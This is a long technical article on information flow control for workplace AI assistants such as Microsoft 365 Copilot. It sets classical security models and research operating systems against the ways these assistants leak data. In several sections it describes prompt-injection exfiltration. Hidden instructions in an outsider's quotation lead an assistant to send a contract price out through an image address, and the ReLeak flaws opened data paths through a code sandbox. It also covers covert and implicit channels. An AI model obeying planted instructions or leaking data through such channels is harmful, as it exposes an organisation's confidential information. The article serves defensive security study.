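# Information flow control for workplace AI assistants: formal models, experiments and recorded leaks

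## How a workplace assistant reads files and sends information out

A workplace AI assistant is a language model with access to an organisation's mail, files and chats. Employees use it to find documents, summarise long threads and draft replies. Newer versions can also send emails, post messages and edit files. A prominent example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. The assistant runs with the permissions of the employee using it, so it can open anything that employee can open. It can then pass the contents to people who don't have permission to open those files.

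Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s under the name information flow control. File permissions determine who may open a file, and information flow control adds rules about where the contents may go after a person or program opens it. Much of the early work concerned programs that a checker could examine line by line. Nobody can examine a language model that way, so it is far from clear how much of the early work applies.

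### One request, from question to answer

Suppose Dana, a project manager at an engineering firm, asks a workplace AI assistant to sum up where the Harlow contract stands and send the summary to Tom.

The assistant first searches for material related to the request and adds it to what Dana typed, a step Microsoft calls "grounding" in its description of Copilot. It searches through Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach an organisation's mail, chats and documents. The search uses an index of shared files from across the organisation. The index stores text as vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings are close together, so Dana can find a file without knowing its name or the words in it. Microsoft says the search returns only what a user already has permission to open. It says some connectors to outside services also follow each user's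 permissions, fetching data live under that user's identity.

Next, the software combines the passages it found with Dana's request and sends them to the model. This combined text is the context, which is all the text the model has when it produces its next output. Dana's might include the draft contract, a memo from the legal department, some emails from Harlow and a chat with Tom. Each of those items had its own list of readers, but the context is a single run of text with no such list unless other software keeps one.

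The model then produces more text. Some of it is an answer, which goes back to the application on Dana's screen. Some of it may be a tool call, a request that ordinary software carries out, either to read more data or to act. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents as models that call tools in a loop until the task is done. The results of earlier calls inform later ones, so the context tends to grow. Dana's request might take one call to look up Tom's address, another to find the latest version of the contract and a third to send the email.

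The tools have quickly gained new abilities. Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork, the part of Copilot that carries out multi-step tasks, lists sending email, posting in Teams, scheduling meetings and managing files. Cowork can do some of this on a schedule, without a new request from the user. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* also lists forwarding entire email threads with their attachments. Until recently, connectors to outside services could only read content. According to Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026), Microsoft's release notes of 1 December 2026 say that connectors can now also create, change and delete it, where the service's publisher offers the tools to do so.

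The assistant asks the user to approve many of these actions first. Cowork shows a preview before it sends or posts anything, though the user can turn off the prompt for that type of action until the conversation ends. Xcelcor found that a user can choose "Always allow" for a connector's tool, which stops the prompts until the user changes the setting or the publisher changes the tool. A preview helps only if Dana notices that one sentence in a summary came from a memo Tom cannot open.

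### The ways out

A sink is any place where information leaves the assistant's control. The simplest sink is the reply on Dana's screen, which doesn't exceed her permissions because she could have read the sources herself. An email is also a sink, and its readers are its recipients. A document saved to a shared folder is a harder case because anyone who can open the folder can read it, including people who join the team next year.

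Data can also leave through sinks that do not look like sending. Microsoft (2025) describes several in an account of its defences. When an answer includes an image hosted on an outside server, the user's browser fetches it automatically, and the address it requests can contain text. Whoever runs the server receives that text without the user clicking anything. A link can also carry data in its address, but the server receives it only if the user follows the link. Web search is another sink. According to a 2024 version of Microsoft's privacy documentation, Copilot writes a search query based on the user's prompt and sends it to Bing.

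The code sandbox, an isolated environment in which an assistant can run code, also becomes a sink if it lets traffic out. Researchers at Cato AI Labs found three flaws in Copilot, together named ReLeak, that could let data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that a documented block on outbound traffic from the sandbox had failed, that Microsoft had patched all three paths by 15 November, and that the researchers knew of no real attacks.

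The narrowest sink carries no text, but an outsider who can observe whether the assistant called a certain tool still learns one bit, a yes or a no. Security researchers call this an implicit flow. In an explicit flow, the output contains the data itself, copied or reworded. A filter that scans outgoing messages for confidential text would miss the implicit flow.

### What access control leaves open

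Access control checks whether someone may open something. In most offices it is discretionary, meaning the owner of a file decides who gets access and can later change that decision. If Dana shares a file with Tom, he can read it. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, which reproduces wording from the American standards institute NIST, lists what a discretionary policy can let anyone with access do. The first item is passing the information on to any other person or program.

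Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets the rules centrally, and neither a file's owner nor a program can waive them. The familiar example is government secrecy, where an official who holds a secret document may not give it to a colleague who lacks clearance, even if sharing it seems sensible.

Whoever sets the rule, a check made when a file is opened cannot control what a program does with the contents once they are in memory. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, observed that conventional mechanisms such as access control and encryption do not directly enforce rules about information flow. Offices have long tolerated this gap because someone who reads a confidential memo usually remembers that it was confidential when she writes her next email. An assistant may read the memo and write an email within seconds, but the list of people allowed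 to read the memo stays behind in the file system.

Information flow control closes the gap with labels, taint tracking and a policy check. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes all three for AI assistants. A label is a mark on a piece of data. A confidentiality label records who may read the data, in its simplest form as a list of names called the reader set. An integrity label records how much to trust the source. Taint tracking carries the labels along as the data moves, so that whatever a program derives from labelled data gets a label too. The policy check is ordinary code that runs before each tool call and tests whether the labels permit the call.

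In Dana's case, suppose that she, Tom and the lawyers may all read the draft contract, but only she and the lawyers may read the legal memo. Only people who may read both files may read a summary drawn from them, so Tom may not. When the model tries to email him the summary, the software checks whether he is a permitted reader and, since he is not, either blocks the message or asks Dana to decide. If she approves, her decision is a declassification, the field's term for deliberately releasing information to someone its label excludes. If the lawyers had already given Tom access to the memo, the software would have sent the email without asking her.

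This method is overly cautious. It keeps Tom off the list even if the summary uses nothing from the memo, because the memo was in the context and the software cannot determine which passages influenced the model's output. Restrictions therefore accumulate over a long conversation, a problem called label creep.

Models are often good at judging what Tom ought to see. The main reason not to rely on those judgements for security, given by Christodorescu and colleagues, is that a monitor that correctly refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests may still fail against an attacker, who can search for the remaining one per cent. A check in ordinary code returns the same result for the same labels every time, whatever the model has read, though that result can still be wrong if the labels are wrong.

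### Hidden instructions and the confused deputy

An attacker can influence the model because it reads text that strangers wrote. In the form of prompt injection that matters for workplace assistants, the attacker puts instructions in an email, document or web page so that the model will follow them when it reads the text for another purpose. The user has done nothing wrong and may never see the instructions.

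In SQL injection, a related problem in older software, an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for, say, a surname. Programmers largely solved this by sending the database its commands and its data separately, so that it never treats the surname as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent separation, because a model takes in one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to favour the user's instructions or by marking which text comes from outside, but he thinks it very possible that nobody will ever rule out prompt injection as they did SQL injection.

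He prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy told the story behind the name in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, kept a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) in a system directory. The staff gave it permission to write in that directory so that it could record statistics about its use there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system allowed it, and the billing records were lost.

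Each check had worked correctly. The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify whether it was using the user's authority or its own for each file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. If the user has to supply such a token for the debugging output, and has none for the billing file, he cannot make the compiler write there.

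An assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It holds Dana's authority over her mail and files, and it reads text from Dana and from anyone who can email her. Hardy could rebuild the compiler to keep its two authorities apart, but that remedy does not transfer to a language model, which David C calls an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to limit what the model can do when confused. He commends a rule of thumb from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Integrity labels are one way to implement that rule. The software around the model tracks whose words are in the context and refuses some actions accordingly, though the model itself remains as confusable as before.

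### Three classes of failure

Leaks through assistants fall into three classes: excess access, misdelivery and exfiltration. Each calls for a different remedy. The common industry term "oversharing" covers the first two, since neither involves an attacker.

**Excess access.** Dana is pricing a bid and asks the assistant what a senior engineer costs per day. It answers from a spreadsheet of named salaries that someone in personnel saved two years ago on a site open to all staff. The system records no permission violation, because Dana had the right to open the file. Personnel intended the salaries to be private but never restricted access to them. The spreadsheet was just as open before the assistant arrived, but Dana would have had to go looking for it. Interviewed about such incidents in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), Michael Bargury of the security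 company Zenity argues that permission systems rested on an assumption that enough friction would deter curious people, and that AI agents do not tire.

Whether a user can find a file through search depends partly on how it was shared. According to Microsoft, a document shared through a company-wide link appears in a user's search results only after she has opened the link. Reader sets copied from file permissions do little to prevent excess access, because the copied label would list all staff, including Dana. The label has to come from another source, such as a central rule about salary data.

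**Misdelivery.** The assistant emails Tom the summary of the Harlow contract, which includes the lowest price the lawyers would accept. That price came from the lawyers' memo, which Dana could read but Tom could not. They are colleagues in the same organisation, and the system records who can read each file, so a program can compare the readers of the sources with the recipients of the message. Copilot already does something like this in Teams group chats, in a feature Microsoft describes as a public preview. It answers from the asker's data, and if other members of the chat lack access to the sources, the asker sees the answer first and has to approve it before the others can see it.

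Whether labels prevent misdelivery depends as much on the policy as on the labels. Microsoft's article gives a sample rule for Teams channel messages that allows a message if everything in the context came from trusted sources. The rule compares permitted readers with channel members only if some of the context came from an untrusted source, so it would allow an accidental leak that involved only trusted documents. In another example from the article, where an assistant answers a whole inbox, the policy compares permitted readers with recipients and would have caught the email to Tom.

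**Exfiltration.** An outsider sends Dana a quotation with instructions hidden in it. A week later, she asks the assistant to compare suppliers. It reads the quotation along with the Harlow contract, and its answer includes an image whose address carries the contract price to the outsider's server. The price has left the organisation because an outsider's text directed a program running with Dana's permissions. Labels allow two checks that can stop this. A confidentiality check detects that the server's owner is not among the contract's readers, and an integrity check detects the outsider's text in the context. Both checks work only if the software treats the image as a sink.

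Excess access also makes exfiltration worse, because an attacker who can use Dana's assistant can reach everything she can open, including the firm's salaries.

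## What the classical models of information flow prove

The theory began with the problem of running a program that the user does not trust. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could give confidential data to a service that someone else wrote and be sure that it would not pass the data to the service's owner. He pointed out that a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas bad work leaves evidence in the output.

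Lampson listed the ways he could think of for the service to leak data. It can save the data in a file in its owner's directory, send a message to another program the owner is running, or hide the data in the bill, since the owner has to get a copy. It can also leak data without sending a message. If the operating system stops one program from opening a file while another is using it, the service can signal a one by holding a file open and a zero by closing it, and the owner's program can read the signal by repeatedly trying to open the file. The service can also change how heavily it uses the machine while the owner's program measures the slowdown. Lampson called this last path a covert channel, because nobody meant the load on the machine to carry information.

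Total isolation would close every path, but Lampson thought it quite impractical. Under his weaker rule, a confined program may call another program only if the customer trusts that program or the system confines it too. This rule still doesn't suit an assistant, whose job includes sending things to people. Lampson's service should send data only to the customer who called it, whereas an office has hundreds of possible recipients, and each document may go to only some of them.

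### No read up, no write down

David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working at the MITRE Corporation for the US Air Force, modelled a system with many files and many readers. Their model gives each file a classification, such as unclassified or secret, and each user a clearance. A program running for a user has that user's clearance, and also a current level, which can be lower. Someone cleared for secrets can therefore work at the unclassified level while writing an unclassified memo. Two rules apply:

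- **No read up.** A program may read a file only if its clearance is at least as high as the file's classification.
- **No write down.** A program may write to a file only if the file's classification is at least as high as the program's current level.

The ordinary file permissions must allow the access as well. The first rule is obvious, but the second looks odd until one considers a program that is allowed to read a secret. Suppose an official with a secret clearance runs such a program:

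1. The program reads a secret file, which the official's clearance allows.
2. The program copies the text into an unclassified file.

A clerk with no clearance then opens the unclassified file. Nobody has read above his clearance, yet the clerk has the secret. The second rule prevents the copy, because a program reading a secret file must be running at the secret level and the unclassified file is below that level.

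In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell (1974) justifies the second rule by the need to keep the system's own records accurate. Once secret text is in an unclassified file, the file's recorded level is wrong, and the system can no longer control who sees the text. Bell exempts "trusted" programs from the rule if someone first demonstrates that they will not mix information in this way. A language model could hardly qualify, since nobody can give that demonstration for it.

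The second rule has a gap that matters for assistants. Bell's argument concerned a program with two files open at once, and his procedure for changing a program's current level checks only the files open at that moment. A program could read the secret file, close it, lower its level and write out what it had kept in memory. Lampson had already required a confined program to keep nothing from one call to the next. An assistant's tool call opens a file, copies its text into the context and closes the file, but the text stays in the context for later calls. The context must therefore keep the file's label after the file is closed.

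### System Z and the problem of changing labels

Supporters of the Bell-LaPadula model could cite the Basic Security Theorem, which states that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and no step adds or keeps an access that breaks the rules. John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory thought the theorem nearly worthless. His 1985 paper, *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, reversed the model's second rule so that programs could copy secrets into unclassified files, and proved the same theorem for the reversed model. The proof works for almost any definition of a secure state, so it cannot show that a particular definition is a good one.

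McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, described System Z, which obeys the original rules against reading up and writing down but protects nothing. Whenever a user asks for access to a file, System Z lowers every user and every file to the lowest level and grants the request. With only one level left, nobody can read up or write down, so every state of the system counts as secure even though everyone can read every file.

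Some who saw the example on an Arpanet mailing list in 1986 replied that the model implicitly included tranquility, the principle that the level of a file in use does not change. Tranquility makes System Z impossible. McLean rejected this reply because the published model did not mention tranquility and one of its example rules violated it. He added that any model enforcing tranquility would be too restrictive to be practical. Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, complained that one recent criticism of the model was based on mistaking an engineering abstraction for a foundational definition and contained errors of reasoning.

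McLean was right that the rules alone don't define security, but his repair also has a weakness. He proposed judging each step a system takes as well as each state, and he forbade any single step from both changing a level and granting access. A system could still lower a file's level while nobody had the file open, then let the file's owner grant access in the next step. Systems therefore need to control who may lower a label and for what reason. If an assistant may relabel a file during a task, the later check on its email will approve whatever the new label permits.

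### Denning's lattice

A single ladder of levels cannot describe most offices. Payroll files and legal files are both confidential, and neither is more secret than the other. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave a general form that covers such cases. It has a set of security classes, which are the possible labels, and two operations on them:

- A → B means that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B.
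- A ⊕ B, the join, is the label of anything computed from data labelled A and data labelled B.

A result computed from sources labelled A₁ to Aₙ may go to a place labelled B only if A₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B.

Denning derived the properties of the arrow from what programs can do. Information may always flow to a place with its own label, since copying a value onto itself changes nothing. If A → B and B → C, then A → C, because otherwise a program could get around a ban on copying from A to C by copying through B. If information may flow both ways between two labels, they are effectively the same label. Together these properties make the arrow a partial order, which is a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked.

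The join of labels A and B, written A ⊕ B, must be the least restrictive label that both may flow to. This means that A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B, and that if A and B may each flow to C, then A ⊕ B may too. If the set of labels is finite and has a lowest member, the labels form a lattice. With this structure, a sequence of operations is secure if each operation is secure by itself. Software around an assistant can therefore check tool calls one at a time, without predicting which calls the model will make next.

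Reader sets are the easiest version to apply to an office. Data may flow to a place only if everyone who can read that place is in the data's reader set. The join is the intersection:

{A, B, C} ⊕ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The letters stand for people. A could not read the second document and D could not read the first, so neither may read a summary of both. The lowest label lists everyone as a permitted reader, and the highest lists no one. Denning's example used markings such as "medical" and "financial" instead. Combined records carry the markings of every record that went into them, and a destination must have all of those markings to receive the result. Adding a required marking is equivalent to removing the permitted readers who lack it.

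The join can still be too permissive. Suppose all staff may see both a list of employees and a list of their salaries in the same order, with the names removed. The intersection of the permitted readers is all staff, so the join lets all staff see the two lists matched up. A firm that considers the combination more sensitive than its parts needs a separate rule to give it a stricter label.

### Biba's integrity rules

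Confidentiality rules keep secrets from flowing out. Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), also written at MITRE for the Air Force, is about keeping bad data from flowing in. Its best-known policy is the mirror image of Bell and LaPadula's:

- **No read down.** A program may not read data less trustworthy than itself.
- **No write up.** A program may not write to anything more trustworthy than itself.

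Under Biba's strict integrity policy, a program that approves payments may not read an email from an unknown sender, and a program that reads such emails may not write to the payment records. An assistant with high integrity therefore could not read an inbox that receives mail from strangers. Biba also described a "low-water mark" policy, which lets a program read anything but lowers its integrity to that of the least trusted thing it has read. Taint tracking for assistants generally works this way, so one message from a stranger marks the whole context as untrusted.

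Integrity only partly mirrors confidentiality. Lecture slides in Purdue University's *CS590U Access Control* point out that a program must read a secret before it can leak it, but it can write bad data without reading any. For example, a language model that has read only trusted files can still put an invented delivery date into a contract summary, and the date would be wrong even though every integrity label was correct. Integrity labels record where text came from, which helps against hidden instructions but does little about a model's own mistakes.

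### Noninterference

Rules about reading and writing cover only the operations that a system's designers thought to list. In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI International started instead from what a person can observe. They defined one group of users as noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

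Their formal version treats the system as a machine that moves from state to state as users issue commands. Let *w* be any sequence of commands, each tagged with the user who gave it. Write w for the state the machine reaches after running *w* from the start, and out(w, *u*) for what user *u* then sees. Let P_G(*w*) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Group G does not interfere with group H if, for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in H:

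out(w, *u*) = out(P_G(w), *u*)

Let G be the lawyers and H be Tom. Noninterference requires that Tom's screen look the same as it would if the lawyers had never used the system, whatever anyone else does. He can't see their memo or a summary of it. He also can't see a notice that a restricted memo prevented an answer, because there would be no such notice without the lawyers. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that one user must know nothing about. The system tells that user the file does not exist, whether or not someone has created it.

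The definition also covers individual commands, so a policy can require that a given command, such as deleting a file, has no effect on what a given user sees. Goguen and Meseguer used this to avoid the "trusted" exemptions that Bell had introduced. They thought it unnecessarily dangerous to leave any part of a system unrestricted, and preferred to write and verify a precise policy for each trusted part.

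For a single program, researchers usually express the same idea by comparing two runs: if the public inputs are the same and only the secret inputs differ, the public outputs must be identical. In *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, Denning and Denning described a check that a compiler can make before a program runs, which can prove that supposedly public results do not depend on confidential input. Such a proof covers every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs tried.

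### Implicit flows

A program can reveal a secret without ever copying it. Denning illustrated this with a program that she credited to J. S. Fenton. The variable `a` is secret, and `b` and `c` start out public:

```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

Suppose software tracks labels while this runs. The tracker is fairly careful: when an assignment depends on a test, the variable that changes also receives the label of whatever the program tested. The two possible runs go like this:

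| | If `a` is true | If `a` is false |
|---|---|---|
| Line 2 | The program skips the assignment, and `c` stays false and public | `c` becomes true and secret |
| Line 3 | `b` becomes true and stays public, because `c` is public | The program skips the assignment, and `b` stays false and public |
| Result | `b` is true and public | `b` is false and public |

In both runs `b` ends up equal to the secret, with a public label. The tracker changes a label only when an assignment happens. When `a` is true, line 2 does nothing, which conveys the information but gives the tracker no event to record. A simpler tracker that follows only copied data would miss this leak and easier ones too.

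Fenton proved that if labels cannot change during the run, checking only the assignments that execute is enough to prevent this leak. If `c` must remain public, the tracker blocks the assignment to it on line 2 because the test there depends on a secret. Line 3 then makes `b` true whatever `a` was. The leak comes from letting labels rise as data arrives, as the label on an assistant's context does.

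Denning showed that the leak is still possible when the program is split between two processes, even if the label of each process can only rise. An assistant could leak information the same way across two conversations. In the first, it reads the lawyers' memo and saves a note only if the Harlow deal is dead. In the second, it looks for the note before emailing Tom a routine reminder. If it finds the note, the context takes on the memo's label and the policy check blocks the email. If it finds no note, the context gains no restriction and the email goes out. Tom can infer from the reminder that the deal is alive, even though every label check worked as designed.

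Refusals can leak information in the same way. Denning noted that a program could encode a secret number as the number of forbidden operations it attempts, which its owner could then read from the log of violations. She also discussed two repairs for the leak in Fenton's program. One, from Fenton and others, restores a variable's old value and label at the end of a conditional branch if the branch raised the label. In her own, the compiler works out in advance which variables a skipped branch might have changed and raises their labels anyway. Her repair doesn't work for a language model, because no one can list its branches. Some later work therefore aims for explicit secrecy, a weaker property that covers forbidden explicit flows but not implicit ones.

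### Declassification and who may decide it

Strict noninterference would also forbid much of what people want computers to do. A login page has to reveal whether a password was right, which depends on the secret password. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic observed in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* that many systems release sensitive information as part of their intended function. Such a system needs declassification, and someone must have the authority to approve it.

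In the military model that authority is central. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, designed labels for settings where people distrust each other and no one authority speaks for all of them. A decentralised label lists owners, and each owner names the readers it accepts. Only people whom every owner accepts may read the data. A summary of the Harlow files might have this label:

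- The legal department permits Dana and the lawyers.
- The sales department permits Dana, Tom and the lawyers.

Dana and the lawyers may read the summary. If the legal department adds Tom to its list, he may read it too. Neither the sales department nor Dana can add him on the legal department's behalf, even though Dana can read the whole summary. This differs from an approval box that lets whoever is using the assistant release anything she can open. But the firm has to keep track of who owns what, and releasing a summary of twenty files may require asking a dozen owners. Myers and Liskov conceded in a later article, *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, that information flow control had been difficult to put into practice.

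An attacker who cannot read the contract price may still be able to influence the program that is allowed to declassify it. In *Enforcing Robust Declassification*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic describe a property called robustness, under which attackers cannot exploit declassification to release more than the designers intended. In particular, an attacker must not be able to trigger a release or choose what it contains.

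Noninterference compares two runs and robust declassification compares four, according to lecture notes from the University of Oregon. The four runs come from pairing two possible secrets with two possible attacker actions. Suppose an outsider sends Dana a harmless quotation and then observes the same thing whether the contract price is £10 million or £12 million. If he can write a different quotation that lets him tell the two prices apart, the declassification isn't robust.

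An approval prompt can fail this test even when Dana is careful. If the outsider's text influenced which paragraph the assistant showed her, he helped choose what she released. In a robust design, only trusted data would affect when the prompt appears and what it offers to send. Myers and colleagues also extended robustness to allow endorsement. For example, Dana could check a supplier's figures and vouch for them, after which the software could treat them as trusted. The outsider would then have whatever influence she had approved, so the guarantee would depend on how well she checked.

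### The arithmetic of label creep

Each document an assistant reads can shorten the list of people who may see its output but can't lengthen it, because joins never add readers.

If a random half of a 100-person firm can read each document, and the half is drawn independently for every document, a given employee can read all *n* documents with probability 0.5ⁿ. The expected number of permitted readers for a summary of *n* documents is therefore 100 × 0.5ⁿ.

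| Documents in the summary | Expected readers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 3 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 0.8 |

After five documents, about three permitted readers remain. The number is closer to four if the count starts with Dana, who must have access to all five for the assistant to read them. A colleague she picks at random has about a 3 per cent chance of being a permitted reader. The policy check would stop nearly every email, and she would probably start approving exceptions without reading them.

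Offices do not share files in a way that fits the assumption that each document's readership is independent. If all five documents sit in one project folder with 50 readers, the summary also has 50 readers. If they come from two such folders with independent memberships, it has about 25. Groups also often nest. If some files are open to the whole firm, some to a department of 40 and some to a team of eight within that department, a summary that draws on all three kinds has eight readers, however many files it uses. Creep depends on the number of different audiences, so a long conversation about one project may cause none.

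Overlap can also leave fewer readers than the independent case. Suppose 48 of the 100 people can read only sales files, another 48 can read only engineering files, and Dana and three colleagues can read both. One document of each kind then leaves four readers, compared with 25 in the independent case. A single restricted file can similarly limit an otherwise ordinary conversation. If Dana discussed the Harlow project with her assistant all morning and then opened one personnel file, she could no longer send the project team anything from that conversation.

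Label creep affects integrity labels in the same way. If one item in ten comes from outside the firm and the assistant reads ten items at random, the chance that the context is still fully trusted is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

### What the theorems assume

All of these results assume that the labels are correct. Denning's model guarantees that data goes only where its label permits, but it provides no way to check whether the label is right. If the salary spreadsheet that personnel left open to all staff had a label copied from its permissions, it would pass every check.

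The results also hold only for the outputs in the model. Goguen and Meseguer assumed their function out(*s*, *u*) includes everything the system shows to a user. They left out anything users learn in other ways, including by inference from information they are allowed to see. A proof that covers email and chat can be correct even if data leaks through an image address that the designers did not list as a sink. Denning thought the primary difficulty in guaranteeing security was detecting every operation that moves information. A check of a program's text can also miss flows that the text doesn't specify, such as those caused by a faulty compiler.

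Denning explicitly left covert channels out of her model. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. For the channels he knew about, he suggested making the program's visible behaviour follow a pattern fixed in advance, by slowing it down or adding spurious disk activity. A customer willing to accept some leakage could instead limit how much a channel carries. If an outsider can observe one yes-or-no signal from an assistant every minute, they receive at most 1,440 bits (180 bytes) a day, which is too slow for copying a mailbox but more than enough to reveal a contract price.

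## How mandatory labels and taint tracking worked in earlier systems

Operating systems enforced labels before there was much theory about them. ADEPT-50, a late-1960s system, raised the label of a running program when it read more sensitive data, much as taint tracking for assistants does now. Later systems show how much overhead labels added and which ordinary tasks they made difficult.

### Military systems and SELinux

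Most systems with mandatory labels served military customers. US Defense Department criteria from 1985 called for at least 16 levels of secrecy and 64 categories, such as "nuclear" or "crypto", according to *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System* (Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, 2005). To read a file, a program needed a high enough level and every category on the file. A security administrator allocated the categories, so an application could not create one for its own customers.

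People sometimes need to release data that these rules keep restricted, so systems also let someone declassify, or "downgrade", it. Some systems let certain users do this after pressing a secure attention key, which connects the user directly to the operating system so that no other program can fake the prompt. ORAC let the originators of data add their own restrictions, but only users with a Downgrader role could remove them. Downgrading lies outside the main security model, as Efstathopoulos and colleagues point out, so the model's guarantees don't cover the decisions most likely to release a secret by mistake.

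The NetTop project kept secrecy levels apart with virtual machines, which are simulated computers running side by side on one real computer. This requires a separate copy of the operating system for each label. That is manageable for a few levels, but an engineering firm may have hundreds of audiences for its files.

SELinux brought mandatory rules to Linux, a general-purpose operating system. An administrator loads a policy into the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the policy limits what each program may do with each file. In *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (2006), Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues accepted that SELinux could isolate an untrusted virus scanner. But they thought that adding such rules to a large existing kernel invited errors, partly because nobody had specified exactly what some Linux operations do. In *Information Flow Control for Standard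 OS Abstractions* (2007), Krohn, Yip and colleagues argued that administrators cannot understand the detailed security logic of every application on a server. According to a research grant abstract reposted by Grantome, retrofitting was also slow and often fell behind changes in commercial software.

All these criticisms come from researchers proposing replacements, none of whom counted faulty policies or surveyed administrators. The point about administrators probably applies to assistants, since whoever manages Copilot for Dana's firm is unlikely to know why the lawyers restricted a particular memo. The military record is less informative about whether office staff would label documents well, because officials who handle secrets mark documents as part of their job, while few people would think to classify a chat message.

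### Three research operating systems

Between 2005 and 2007, overlapping groups of researchers, mostly at MIT, Stanford and UCLA, built Asbestos, HiStar and Flume. Any program on these systems could create its own labels and decide who could remove them. The researchers assumed that application code would contain bugs, so they put the checks outside it. A policy check for an AI assistant similarly runs outside the assistant.

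**Asbestos** gives each process (a running program) two labels. The send label records whose data the process has seen, and the receive label limits what it may accept. When one process sends a message to another, the kernel compares the sender's send label with the recipient's receive label. If the kernel delivers the message, the recipient's send label rises to the join of its own send label and the sender's.

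Under these rules, a web server that has handled requests from Alice and Bob has received both people's data and can reply to neither. The Asbestos team solved this with "event processes", which give each user a private copy of whatever memory the server changes, with its own labels. Alice's copy never receives Bob's data, so it can always answer her. Each stored session used about 1.5 pages of memory, or 6 kilobytes.

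The team adapted an existing web server, OKWS, to run this way. Each website's own code was untrusted, meaning that a bug in it could not break the separation between users. The rest of the server, including the password checker, the database gateway and the network software, remained trusted or privileged. A user published a profile through a declassifier that could release only that user's data, so a bug in the declassifier could not expose anyone else's.

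Asbestos also hides some refusals, because they can leak information. A program that sends a message may receive a success code even if the kernel discards the message, since an error would let programs signal to each other through failures. This would be awkward in an office. If an assistant discarded Dana's email to Tom and reported success, she would believe he had received it.

**HiStar** labels every object the kernel manages, including files and threads (the running parts of a program). A thread must request any rise in its label, because the automatic rises in Asbestos could leak information. The main demonstration used ClamAV, a virus scanner with more than 40,000 lines of code. A scanner must read private files and needs regular updates from the internet, so a compromised one could easily steal data. On HiStar, a 110-line program called `wrap` starts the scanner under a label that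 keeps it away from the network and the updater. Only `wrap` can remove that label, and it sends the scan result to the user's screen. The user has to trust `wrap` and a kernel of about 15,000 lines, but not the scanner.

An assistant that only answered questions on Dana's screen could work the same way. Sending email is harder because, if Tom isn't allowed to read everything the assistant has read, something has to judge whether the message is safe to release to him, which 110 lines of code cannot do for a paragraph about a contract.

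**Flume** runs on ordinary Linux and places a monitor program between the kernel and the applications it confines. Each process carries a set of secrecy tags and a set of integrity tags. If Bob's files carry the secrecy tag *b*, a text editor can add *b* to its own secrecy tags and read the files, but it then cannot use the network. Only a program holding Bob's release privilege can remove the tag.

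Krohn and colleagues used Flume to protect MoinMoin, a wiki with 91,000 lines of code. The original code checked read permission in 41 places and write permission in 19, and public databases listed at least five recent flaws that let users bypass the checks. The team moved the security decisions into a new module of about 1,000 lines and changed about 1,000 lines of the existing code. The inherited code still had two of the known flaws, and Flume stopped both from revealing private pages. This is good evidence that labels can limit the harm from unfixed bugs. The work also exposed an undocumented leak. A user named Bob could discover that a secret page called ReasonsToFireBob existed by trying to create a page with that name.

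Indexing and hit counters failed with permission errors because they passed data through shared files, and the team did not have time to write the special declassifiers that could have restored them. The loss of indexing matters for workplace assistants because they depend on an index of everyone's files. The indexer has to be a trusted program because it holds text from every restricted document and must return only what the person searching is allowed to open.

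None of this shows how staff would cope with the refusals. Krohn's team tested the wiki with computer-generated requests, and Zeldovich's team had never administered HiStar in production.

### TaintDroid and the phone apps

In *TaintDroid*, Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) modified Android phones to label private data and track what other companies' existing apps did with it. Android ran most app code through an interpreter, a program that carries out another program's instructions. The team changed the interpreter to store a 32-bit tag beside each variable, with one bit for each kind of private data, such as location or contacts. When an app combined two values, the result received the tags of both. Each file and each message between apps had one tag for all its contents, much as an assistant's context has one label for everything in it.

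When tagged data reached the network, TaintDroid logged the app, the kind of data and the destination. The team chose 30 popular apps at random from 358 that could use the internet and at least one of the phone's location, camera or microphone. They used each app by hand and recorded 105 transmissions of tagged data. They judged 37 clearly legitimate and the other 68, from 20 apps, potential misuse. Half of the 30 apps sent the user's location to advertising or analytics servers. Four of those apps sent it in a binary format, which a simple search of the traffic for coordinates could have missed.

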